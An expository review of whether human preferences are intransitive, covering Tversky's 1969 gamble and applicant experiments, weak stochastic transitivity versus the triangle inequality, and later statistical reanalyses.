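# How robust is the evidence that human preferences are intransitive?

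## What transitivity requires and why inconsistent choices make it hard to test

Transitivity requires that a person who prefers option A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must also prefer tea to cocoa. If they prefer cocoa to tea instead, their preferences are intransitive and form a cycle. Economists and psychologists usually treat transitivity as a basic condition of rational choice, and most theories of how people actually choose also imply it.

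Researchers disagree about whether people's preferences are in fact transitive. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people who chose repeatedly between simple gambles made choices that formed predictable cycles, and many experimenters have reported cycles since. Other researchers, often using the same data, have replied that people with transitive preferences could have made the same choices, because people make mistakes and change their minds. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) write that the literature had long been stuck because nobody could separate preferences from noise.

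### Preferences, rankings and utility

The formal treatment starts from the relation "x is at least as good as y", which holds between pairs of options for a given person. The person strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but not vice versa, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The relation is complete if it holds in at least one direction for every pair, so that the person can compare any two options. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

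Preferences over a finite set of options form a ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed, exactly when they are complete and transitive. This ranking is ordinal, meaning it doesn't show how much better one option is than another. An ordinal utility function u expresses the same ranking in numbers, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y.

One half of this result is immediate, since numbers are completely and transitively ordered. For the other half, let u(x) be the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so u(x) is no lower than u(y). If x is strictly better than y, u(x) is higher, because it counts x and u(y) does not. Completeness guarantees that these cases cover every pair. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of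 Preferences* that the result extends to countable sets.

A cycle rules out any such function. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and suppose u(x) > u(y) whenever the person prefers x to y:

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A),
so u(A) > u(A), which no number satisfies.

The difference between cyclic preferences and unreliable answers matters to anyone who builds an AI system to act on the preferences of a particular person, the system's principal. The system can try to recover a principal's ranking from unreliable answers, but if the preferences run in a cycle, there is no ranking to recover.

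A person can also lack a full ranking because they have never worked out how two options compare. Their preferences are then incomplete, even if they contain no cycle. Researchers testing transitivity have had trouble distinguishing incomplete preferences from cyclic ones because of how they ask their questions.

### The same question twice

Cycles are hard to find because people sometimes give different answers to the same question. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) tabulates the answers of 327 people who chose twice between each pair of five gambles modelled on Tversky's, in which a better chance of winning comes with a smaller prize. About 20% to 22% changed their answer on each pair of neighbouring gambles, which differ least, and 7% to 17% did on pairs further apart.

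With that much variation, one cyclic set of answers is weak evidence. A person who has a firm ranking of three options but gives the wrong answer on each pair one time in ten will produce a cycle in 9% of passes through the three questions.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described the general problem in the 1990s. Transitivity is a yes-or-no property of preferences, but experiments measure how often people make each choice, and those choices vary. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) divide Luce's challenge into two tasks. Researchers must first restate transitivity as a claim about choice probabilities, then test that claim with suitable statistics. The first task is already difficult because the restatement depends on why people's choices vary.

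Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, distinguish two reasons a person's choices may vary. The person may make an error, such as misreading the question, forgetting part of it, combining the information badly or pressing the wrong button, while the underlying preference stays the same. Or the preference itself may change because the person comes to weigh prizes and probabilities differently. Even careful people can make errors. In Birnbaum's example, someone who lifts two gold coins, one of 100 grams and one of 105, has about a 20% chance of judging the lighter one heavier. A person who chooses the lighter coin for this reason still prefers more gold.

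Researchers have often modelled either errors or changing preferences, but not both. In a pure error model, a person has one fixed ranking, and every departure from it is a mistake. Regenwetter and colleagues find this unsatisfying for people who split their choices nearly evenly, because it implies an error rate near 50%. They prefer a mixture model without errors, in which every choice follows some transitive ranking but the ranking may change from one choice to the next. Birnbaum objects that some people sometimes pick a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative, which no theorist would count as a true preference. Both objections seem fair, and each of the two standard tests of transitivity works under one of these models but fails under the other.

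### Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality

Tversky counted x as preferred to y when a person chooses x over y more than half the time. His version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity (WST), requires that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least half the time. WST holds exactly when some ranking of the options agrees with all of the person's majority choices.

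Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) is a suitable test under the pure error model. If a person has one strict ranking and errs less than half the time on each pair, the majority choice on every pair matches the ranking, so WST must hold. Tversky made the broader claim that violations "cannot be attributable to inconsistency alone". This is correct if inconsistency means only error, but not if it includes changes of ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a case in which such changes alone produce a violation.

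A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, so weak stochastic transitivity (WST) fails. She explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and her ranking by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she starts beside the library, and it is B, C, A. On Fridays she starts across the street from the coffee shop, and it is C, A, B. Each day's ranking is transitive, but her majority choices form a cycle because two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A.

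The arithmetic is the same as in the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, though no voter's own preferences form a cycle. The adviser resembles a committee whose members take turns deciding. The paradox also affects experiments that pool many participants' answers. Birnbaum (2020) notes in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that a group can violate WST when every member is transitive but the members disagree.

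The mixture model calls for a different test. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any strict ranking of the options makes at least one of them true and at most two, while a cycle makes all three true or none. A person who moves among rankings therefore has choice probabilities that add up, around the cycle, to at least 1 and at most 2. In forced choice P(C,A) = 1 − P(A,C), so the upper limit becomes

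P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1,

and the lower limit is the same condition with the options relabelled. This is the triangle inequality (TI), and under the mixture model it holds for every three options. For the adviser the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit.

Conversely, if forced-choice probabilities for up to five options satisfy every triangle inequality, some mixture of strict rankings produces them. With more than five options, the probabilities must also satisfy further inequalities. According to a companion paper by the same three researchers, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a complete description of the mixture model for seven options takes 87,472 inequalities.

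TI can fail where WST holds. Jim considers switching to another student's adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. That adviser's majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C, so they satisfy WST. But .9 + .9 − .7 = 1.1, which exceeds 1 and so violates TI. Someone who moved about the campus and always picked the nearest place could not produce these numbers. A person who is nearer to A than to B on 90% of occasions, and nearer to B than to C on 90%, must be nearer to A than to C on at least 80%. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that, of the two advisers, only the second's rationality is open to question.

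That conclusion doesn't hold if people make errors. Suppose a person has the single ranking A, B, C and errs 5% of the time on A against B, 5% on B against C and 25% on A against C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then .95, .95 and .25. They add up to 2.15, over the limit of 2, although this person's preferences never change and never form a cycle. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, makes the same point with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, which give exactly the probabilities of the supposedly irrational adviser. In general, choices based on one fixed ranking violate TI whenever the error rate between the best and worst options exceeds the sum of the error rates on the two adjacent pairs.

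Errors of this kind may be uncommon. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite long-standing evidence that people err most when two options are close in value, so in a ranking of three they should err least on the outermost pair, which is furthest apart. Birnbaum's own 2011 estimates of error rates for the five gambles run from 4% to 13%, and in none of the ten possible triples does the outermost pair's rate reach the sum of the other two. These are group averages, so they do not rule out the pattern in individuals. Still, such errors seem a weaker defence of transitivity when TI fails than changing rankings are when WST fails.

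Both tests can also miss cycles. The table compares the examples so far with two in which most or all of the underlying preferences are cyclic.

| What the person does | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | WST | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, without error | .67 | .67 | .33 | fails | holds |
| Follows ABC, with errors of 10%, 10% and 30% | .90 | .90 | .70 | holds | fails |
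| Follows ABC, with errors of 5%, 5% and 25% | .95 | .95 | .75 | holds | fails |
| Has the cycle A over B over C over A two thirds of the time, and its reverse one third | .67 | .67 | .33 | fails | holds |
| Has each of the two cycles a third of the time, and ABC a third | .67 | .67 | .67 | holds | holds |

The fourth row has the same choice probabilities as the first, so an experimenter who keeps only the proportions for each pair cannot distinguish Jim's adviser, who always has a ranking, from a person who never has one. Birnbaum used a nearly identical pair of examples in 2011 to argue that researchers should record which answers a person gives together in one pass through the questions. The last row satisfies both tests even though two thirds of its preference patterns are cycles.

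Failing both tests is stronger evidence against transitivity than failing only one. Suppose a person switches among rankings and also makes errors, at a rate below one half that depends only on the pair and not on which option the person truly prefers. Such errors move each choice probability towards one half but never past it. If the observed probabilities around a cycle are all above one half, the probabilities without errors must therefore be at least as high. Those cannot add up to more than 2, so the observed ones cannot either. A person who chose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each would fail both tests, and neither changing rankings nor such errors, alone or together, could explain the choices. A defender of transitivity would have to assume that errors are more likely in one direction than the other. Experimenters observe only proportions from a limited number of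 trials, so they have to allow for chance before concluding that either condition has failed.

### Forced choice

Most experiments on transitivity use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of two options and cannot report indifference or indecision. This format produces clean data, but it makes every answer look like a strict preference.

Someone who is indifferent among three options and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles and the other six match a ranking. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to the ten questions match a ranking, so random answers contain at least one cycle 88% of the time.

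Repeating the questions does not remove the problem. The true probabilities are all one half, which satisfies both WST and TI, but the majority choices in the sample are still random. If the experimenter asks each of the three questions 21 times, the chance that the majority choices form a cycle is still one in four. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that when choice probabilities are near one half, statistical tests of WST on small samples may produce false alarms extremely often. They add that indifference was plausible for some of the pairs in Tversky's experiment.

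Indecision is harder to deal with than indifference. In an example Birnbaum discusses, a person choosing between trips to Rome and Paris picks each half the time. They always take Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone, but still pick it over Paris only half the time. If the cities were tied in a fixed ranking, the person would always choose Rome plus one dollar over Paris.

One natural reading is that the person's preferences are incomplete because they have no settled comparison between the two cities. The choice probabilities violate WST because the person chooses Rome over Paris half the time and Paris over Rome plus a dollar half the time, but never chooses Rome over Rome plus a dollar. They satisfy TI, because a person who favoured Rome on half of all occasions and Paris on the rest would produce the same probabilities. An experimenter who allows only two answers cannot tell whether this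 person keeps changing rankings or has no settled ranking.

This also limits what a failed test can establish. A forced-choice experiment tests transitivity jointly with completeness and the absence of ties, and these two extra conditions rule out most transitive relations. Five options have 120 strict rankings, 541 rankings if ties are allowed, and 154,303 transitive relations of any kind. Data that fit no mixture of the 120 strict rankings might still come from a person whose preferences are transitive but include ties or pairs the person cannot compare. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting participants say they are indifferent, an option Tversky's participants did not have.

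## Tversky's 1969 experiments and the choice rules behind them

Tversky set out to produce cycles. He listed seven earlier experiments on preferences, none of which had found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity (WST), and suggested that the experimenters had lacked a theory for choosing which options to use. If cycles come from a particular way of comparing options, only some sets of options will produce them. He therefore started with a choice rule that leads to cycles, designed options to reveal them, and looked for people who seemed to use the rule.

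Tversky also used fewer options and repeated each choice more often. Earlier experimenters had mostly used many options, repeated each choice a few times, and counted the cyclic triples. With many options, at most about a quarter of all triples can be cyclic, which is also the proportion expected from coin flips. With five options, the maximum is half of the ten triples, so strongly cyclic preferences are easier to tell from random answers.

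### The lexicographic semiorder

A person who uses a lexicographic semiorder compares two options on the more important attribute first. If the options differ on it by more than some threshold, the person chooses the better one on that attribute. Otherwise the person treats them as equal and chooses by a second attribute. "Lexicographic" refers to alphabetical order, in which second letters matter only when the first letters match. "Semiorder" is Luce's term for an ordering in which small differences don't count.

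In Tversky's example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but ignores IQ differences of up to 3 points because the scores are not perfectly reliable. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben has 123 and four years, and Cara has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cara, because the IQs in each pair differ by only 3 points and the employer therefore chooses the more experienced candidate. But Cara's IQ is 6 points above Ann's, so the employer prefers Cara to Ann.

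The gambles in his main experiment have the same structure. Each pays the stated amount with the stated probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose a person ignores differences in probability of 1/24 and 2/24 but not larger ones. The person then chooses by payoff in the seven pairs that lie one or two steps apart, picking the gamble nearer the top of the table each time. In the other three pairs, the person chooses by probability, picking d over a, e over b and e over a. One resulting cycle is a over c, c over e and e over a. Five of the ten triples are cyclic, the most possible with five options.

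Other thresholds produce different cycles or none. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) list three cyclic triples for a threshold between one and two steps, and three different ones for a threshold between three and four. A person whose threshold is below one step always goes by probability, and one whose threshold is above four steps always goes by payoff, so neither has any cycles.

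### The additive difference model

A person using a lexicographic semiorder throws information away. Once the gap in probability exceeds the threshold, no payoff, however large, can make up for it. Tversky thought this too restrictive for many decisions, and proposed a more general model in which people weigh every difference. In the additive difference model, x is at least as good as y exactly when

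φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] ≥ 0.

Here x₁ is the value of option x on the first attribute, and u₁ gives that value's worth to the person. The difference function φ₁ converts the gap between the two options on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. Each difference function is continuous and increasing, and equal gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so φ(−δ) = −φ(δ). The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which the difference function for the main attribute is flat for small gaps and then jumps.

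If every difference function is a straight line, the sum separates into a total for x minus a total for y. Each option then has its own utility, and preferences are transitive. With curved functions, it matters whether people total up each option separately or compare options one attribute at a time. Tversky suggested that this depends on how people receive the information. Voters, for example, are more likely to evaluate each candidate as a whole when the candidates each present a full programme, and more likely to compare them on each issue and add up the differences when the campaign covers one issue at a time.

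His theorem states when the model gives transitive preferences:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive exactly when φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t, meaning that the two difference functions have the same shape and differ only in the unit of measurement.
- With three or more attributes, they are transitive exactly when every difference function is linear.

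With one attribute, the person always chooses the option that is better on it, so no cycle can arise. With two attributes, d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between x and y. If the functions have the same shape, x is at least as good as y when φ₂(td₁) ≥ φ₂(−d₂). Because φ₂ is increasing, this is the same as td₁ + d₂ ≥ 0. The shape of φ₂ therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the person chooses as if each option had the utility tu₁ + u₂.

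With three attributes, this cancellation no longer works, because the person may have to weigh two curved terms against a third. Suppose someone squares each gap, so that an advantage of 3 counts for 9 points and a disadvantage of 3 for −9. Take three options with these scores:

| Option | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| y | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 6 |

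x beats y, because 1 + 9 − 9 = 1. y beats z, because 9 + 1 − 9 = 1. But z beats x, because 36 − 16 − 16 = 4. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than two small gaps of the same total size. Over the two smaller comparisons, the advantages on the first two attributes add up to 20 points and the disadvantages on the third to 18. When the person compares x directly with z, these become 32 and 36, and the balance tips the other way.

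The same thing happens with any curve. If preferences are transitive, the two-attribute result implies that all the difference functions have the same shape, so after a change of units we can write φ for all of them. Ties must be transitive too: if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z. So if advantages of a and b exactly offset a disadvantage of c, and advantages of a′ and b′ exactly offset one of c′, then a + a′ and b + b′ must exactly offset c + c′. The offsetting disadvantage is therefore a linear function of the two advantages. It equals a when b is zero and b when a is zero, so c = a + b. This gives φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b), and the only continuous increasing functions with that property are straight lines through zero.

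So a person who weighs every piece of information, with no threshold, will still have cyclic preferences among some options if even one difference function is curved. But the theorem concerns attributes that vary continuously, and a given small set of options may contain no cycle. Tversky warned that cycles could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. An experiment that finds none is therefore only weak evidence against the model.

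The model also rules out cyclic preferences on any single attribute. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *‘Additive difference’ models without additivity and subtractivity*, place it between the standard additive utility model, which is always transitive, and a more general family that allows cycles even on one attribute. They find it more natural for intransitivity to arise only when people combine attributes. Tversky promised to publish axioms for the model, but the analyses Bouyssou and Pirlot list are by others, starting with Fishburn's 1980 analysis of the two-attribute case.

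### Experiment I: gambles

The gambles have two attributes, so under the additive difference model cycles require people to treat gaps in probability differently from gaps in payoff. Tversky encouraged this by printing each gamble's payoff as a number on a card and showing the probability of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents in payoff and 15 degrees on the disc, and the difference in angle was harder to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff, and between distant gambles by probability or expected value.

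Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Each chose three times between every pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e, with other gambles mixed in as fillers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it at least two times out of three. He invited back the eight students who preferred the gamble with the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but also preferred e to a.

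A student who chose at random would have met the pretest criterion 16% of the time, so the eight who met it are well above the three or so expected by chance. But a student with transitive preferences could also meet it. Someone with the ranking e, a, b, c, d would pass, because they follow payoff on three neighbouring pairs and prefer e to a. The pretest selected people who were likely to have cycles, and Tversky still had to test whether they did.

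The eight students attended one session of about 45 minutes each week for five weeks. In each session they chose four times between every pair of the five gambles, for a total of 20 choices per pair. An equal number of filler choices made it harder for them to remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of the gambles they had chosen and were paid only what they won.

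Subject 1 shows the predicted pattern most completely. The table gives the proportion of times this student chose the row gamble over the column gamble.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | .75 | .70 | .45 | .15 |
| b | | .85 | .65 | .40 |
| c | | | .80 | .60 |
| d | | | | .85 |

All ten of the student's majority choices match a lexicographic semiorder with a threshold between two and three steps, so five triples are cyclic. Four of these cycles are less clear because each depends on either the pair a and d, where the student's choices split 9 to 11, or the pair b and e, where they split 8 to 12. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split 9 to 11 or more evenly about half the time. The clearest cycle is a over c (14 of 20), c over e (12 of 20) and e over a (17 of 20).

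The proportions also change more gradually than a strict threshold would suggest. On average, the student chose the higher payoff 81% of the time for gambles one step apart, 65% for two steps, 43% for three and 15% for four. This looks more like a person weighing growing differences than one who ignores them up to a fixed point. When Ranyard and colleagues later fitted models to the choices, a version of the additive difference model did better than a threshold model for most of the eight participants.

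Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST), always in the predicted direction. Tversky argued that random choice would have produced violations equally often in both directions.

He also tested each student separately with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without a restriction. Without the restriction, the best estimate of each choice probability is the observed proportion. To impose WST, Tversky replaced the proportions that conflicted with it by one half. He then calculated

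Q = −2 ln(likelihood under WST ÷ likelihood without restriction),

which is zero if WST fits perfectly and grows as the fit gets worse. For Subject 1 he replaced three proportions and obtained Q = 11.82. The pair a and e alone accounts for 10.8 of this, because a true probability of one half makes a split of 3 to 17 very unlikely.

Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity (WST) at the 5% level for five of the eight students, but Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had compared his test statistic, Q, with the wrong distribution. The test rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one student. Comparing the two results somewhat favours the semiorder, because the version he tested restricted only the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e, and he had selected the students for showing roughly the pattern it predicts on those same pairs.

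Another 36 Harvard undergraduates, who were not preselected, answered the pretest questions for three sets of gambles. Set I was the original. Set II had the same payoffs but twice the gaps in probability, and Set III had the original probabilities but payoffs only 10 cents apart. Thirteen students met the pretest criterion with Set I, six with Set II and eight with Set III. Random answers would have led five or six of the 36 to meet the criterion for any one set, so only the result for Set I is clearly above chance. The cyclic pattern thus depended on probability gaps small enough to ignore and payoff gaps large enough to matter.

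### Experiment II: college applicants

In his second experiment, Tversky used college applicants instead of gambles. He asked 36 undergraduates which of two hypothetical applicants a college should admit. A chart for each applicant showed percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants who ranked higher on intellectual ability always ranked lower on the other two.

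The instructions largely described a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other factors had some value too, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. A student who took this seriously had good reason to ignore small differences in intellectual ability.

In the preliminary session, each student saw every possible pair of ten applicants once and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants' intellectual ability ran from the 63rd to the 90th percentile in steps of three. To continue, a student had to choose the applicant who was better on the two lesser attributes in at least six of the nine neighbouring pairs, and the applicant with higher intellectual ability in at least seven of the ten most distant pairs. Fifteen of the 36 students met both criteria. If all 36 had answered at random,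 one or two would have been expected to do so.

Tversky then estimated each student's threshold, the gap in intellectual ability that best separated the choices the student had made on the lesser attributes from those made on intellectual ability. For one student it was 9 percentile points. He used these estimates to build four sets of five new applicants, with steps in intellectual ability of 3, 6, 9 or 12 points, and gave each student the set that matched their threshold. About two weeks later the 15 students chose three times between each pair in their set, again with fillers.

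On average, 30.7% of each student's triples were cyclic. Some cycles would appear by chance even if WST held, because three answers are too few to show reliably which option a person usually prefers. Tversky calculated that the best-fitting choice probabilities would give 19.9% under WST, significantly less than he observed, and 30.2% under the semiorder. Fourteen of the 15 students had more cyclic triples than expected under WST.

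The students' answers were far from random, although purely random answers would make 25% of triples cyclic, not far below the observed figure. The students followed the lesser attributes in 140 of 180 choices between neighbouring applicants, and intellectual ability in 117 of 135 choices between the most distant applicants. One student always followed intellectual ability and had no cycles. Each student judged each pair only three times, so the experiment provides little evidence about any one student. Tversky considered three answers per pair too few for his likelihood-ratio test, and Regenwetter and colleagues left the experiment out of their reanalysis for the same reason.

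### What the participants said

None of the students in the second experiment had noticed their cycles, and a few emphatically denied that they could have any and asked to see the record. After seeing the evidence, one student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the semiorder, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose and thought they had probably made some decisions that way.

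The gamblers responded similarly. Subject 4 described the semiorder almost exactly. He said he took the higher payoff when the difference in probability was small and the better chance of winning when it was big. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Most students said people are transitive and ought to be. Tversky thought cycles usually go unnoticed because people decide in sequence and rarely return to an option they have rejected. He imagined a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The man adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car, until the total reaches $2,593. He may then prefer the simple car, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

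The students knowingly used the rule, so their choices were not just accidental errors. But the students did not endorse the cycles that the rule produced, and Tversky cites some earlier evidence that people shown their own cycles tend to change their choices to remove them.

### What Tversky claimed

Tversky asked whether an experimenter could reliably produce preference cycles, and under what conditions. He wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. He concluded that some people are intransitive in suitable conditions, and that their cycles "cannot be attributed to momentary fluctuations or random variability".

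Tversky did not think people who make cyclic choices were necessarily irrational. He accepted the standard argument that someone with cyclic preferences could lose money by paying for one exchange after another until they were back where they started. But he argued that comparing complicated options in full takes effort, and that a simple rule may approximate a person's "true preference" very well in most situations. He had designed his gambles to exploit the rare situations where such a rule fails. On this view, a person can make cyclic choices and still have an underlying ranking that those choices approximate badly.

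Later writers often drew stronger conclusions from the experiments than Tversky did. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 studies published after 1985 that cite him as showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice models in general. Tversky later developed prospect theory with Daniel Kahneman. In that theory, people may first discard small differences, but they then evaluate each option separately, which gives transitive preferences.

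### What selecting participants does to the evidence

Tversky held that the pretest was irrelevant to whether any given person consistently violates WST. This is right for the claim he was making, because the 20 choices per pair came after the pretest. A transitive person who had met the criterion by luck would have had no particular tendency to produce cycles in the following weeks. When violations may be rare, it is reasonable to look for them first in the people most likely to show them.

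Selection matters when counting false alarms. Regenwetter and colleagues call the eight students "cherry-picked" and ask how many of all 18 would have shown significant violations, assuming that the other ten would have shown none. Tversky's count gives five, and the probability of five or more false alarms in 18 tests at the 5% level is about 0.2%. But in Regenwetter and colleagues' own test, only one of the eight significantly violates the triangle inequality, and one false alarm in 18 is about what chance would produce. So the selection objection is serious only if the corrected statistics leave very few significant violations.

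Because Tversky selected his subjects, his experiment also can't show how common cycles are. As Ranyard and colleagues note, he never tested the ten students he screened out, and some of them could have had cycles of other kinds. The best evidence on frequency comes from studies that didn't preselect people. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested 744 students on gambles with Tversky's probabilities, 417 with his original payoffs and 327 with payoffs 100 times as large. Only 62, or 8%, met a version of his pretest criterion, compared with 44% of his first group and 36% of his second. Earlier, smaller replications by Montgomery (1977) and by Budescu and Weiss (1987) found rates of about a third.

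Part of the gap comes from how the probabilities were displayed. The 744 students saw them as numbers. In a second experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez showed 321 others discs like Tversky's. Of those who saw only the discs, 17% met the criterion, compared with 6% of those who also saw the numbers. Among 340 people recruited online, the figures were 27% and 19%.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that some people can't see the difference between two similar discs. A person who takes two probabilities to be equal will sensibly choose the higher payoff, and could produce a cycle even if they evaluate every gamble separately and consistently. Such a cycle would reflect their eyesight rather than their preferences. Tversky's second experiment is open to the same doubt, since he expected the charts to make small differences in intellectual ability hard to judge.

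They also tested whether people who met the criterion compare gambles attribute by attribute. One question offered a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25, or a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25. Another offered the same amounts with a 95% chance of each gamble's larger amount. The two gambles in each question have the same probabilities, so someone who considers only differences will ignore probability and answer both questions the same way. Of the 37 people in the second experiment who met the criterion, 26 consistently took the safer gamble in the first question and the riskier one in the second. This is evidence against both of Tversky's models for those people, though they may have used one rule for nearly identical gambles and another for these. Poor eyesight can't be the whole explanation, because 4 of 11 people in Budescu and Weiss's study met the criterion after reading the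 gambles as text.

The pretest also helps show whether cycles are only noise, because if they were, a person's answers in one session would not predict cycles in another. Ranyard and colleagues checked this in four studies, including Tversky's, by testing whether a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST) best fit each person's choices. Such a model fit best for 19 of the 29 people whose other choices had predicted a violation. Two of the studies also tested people who were not predicted to violate WST. In those two, such a model fit best for 9 of the 16 people predicted to violate WST and 4 of the 31 others.

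The tendency to violate WST therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, as Tversky believed. This stability counts against the violations being pure chance, but not against their coming from rankings that change in a regular pattern. Jim's adviser, who always picks the place nearest her last class, would produce the same cycle of majority choices as long as her timetable stayed the same.

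## Reanalyses that allow each person's ranking to change

Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, corrected the distribution Tversky had used for his test statistic, Q. With their correction, only one of his eight students, instead of five, significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

### The error in Tversky's test

Tversky used the ordinary chi-square distribution, which applies when a hypothesis fixes probabilities at exact values. If the hypothesis is that a choice probability equals one half, almost every sample will differ slightly from that value, and Q measures the difference. WST only sets limits on the probabilities. Suppose a probability must be at least one half, and its true value is exactly one half. About half of all samples then fall on the permitted side, and Q is zero for them. The other half give a positive Q, which follows a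 chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The cut-off for a 5% test is therefore 2.71, not the 3.84 of the ordinary distribution.

With two such limits on two separate pairs, a quarter of samples break neither limit, half break one and a quarter break both. Statisticians call the resulting weighted mixture of chi-square distributions a chi-bar-square distribution. Its weights depend on how many limits the true probabilities lie on, which the researcher doesn't know. Iverson and Falmagne used the most conservative distribution compatible with WST, which requires the largest Q to reject WST. This reduces false rejections but misses some real violations.

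Some of Tversky's Q values were also too large, because he did not always compare the data with the best-fitting of the 120 rankings that WST allows, as a likelihood-ratio test requires. For Subject 4, the student who described the lexicographic semiorder almost exactly, Tversky set the choice probabilities for the neighbouring pairs b–c, c–d and d–e to one half. This amounts to assuming the ranking e, d, c, b, a, and gives Q = 15.94, the highest of the eight values. But the ranking c, d, e, b, a conflicts with only two of this student's majorities, 13 to 7 and 12 to 8, and reduces Q to 2.6. For Subject 1, the best-fitting ranking is b, c, d, e, a, which reduces Q from 11.8 to 9.3. That is then the highest Q in the group, so Subject 1 is presumably the one whose violation survived.

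Newer methods calculate the chi-bar-square weights at each person's best-fitting probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. With these methods, Ranyard and colleagues found significant WST violations in three of the eight participants. The difference between one and three matters because Tversky selected the eight from 18 students he had screened. If none of the ten he excluded would have shown a significant violation, the total would be one or three in 18 tests. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive in 18 tests is 60%, and the chance of at least three is about 6%.

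Few researchers noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. Fewer than ten of the latter mentioned that Iverson and Falmagne had overturned Tversky's analysis.

Iverson, one of the two critics, later reached the opposite result. In *A Bayesian approach to testing decision making axioms* (2005), Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared how well several models accounted for Tversky's data and found the most support for Tversky's own conclusions. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the mixture model, in which every choice follows some strict ranking but the ranking may change. That objection seems right, since Jim's adviser would also fail WST even though she always has a ranking.

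### The linear ordering polytope

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober therefore tested the mixture model directly. With three options, a person's choice probabilities, P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C), are the coordinates of a point in a unit cube. Someone who always follows the ranking A, B, C is at the corner (1,1,1), and each of the other five rankings has its own corner. The remaining two corners, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), represent the two cycles.

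If a person switches among rankings, their choice probabilities are a weighted average of the ranking corners. All such averages form a flat-sided solid called the linear ordering polytope (a "linear order" is a strict ranking). It is the cube with the two cyclic corners cut off, and each cut corresponds to one of the two triangle inequalities (TI).

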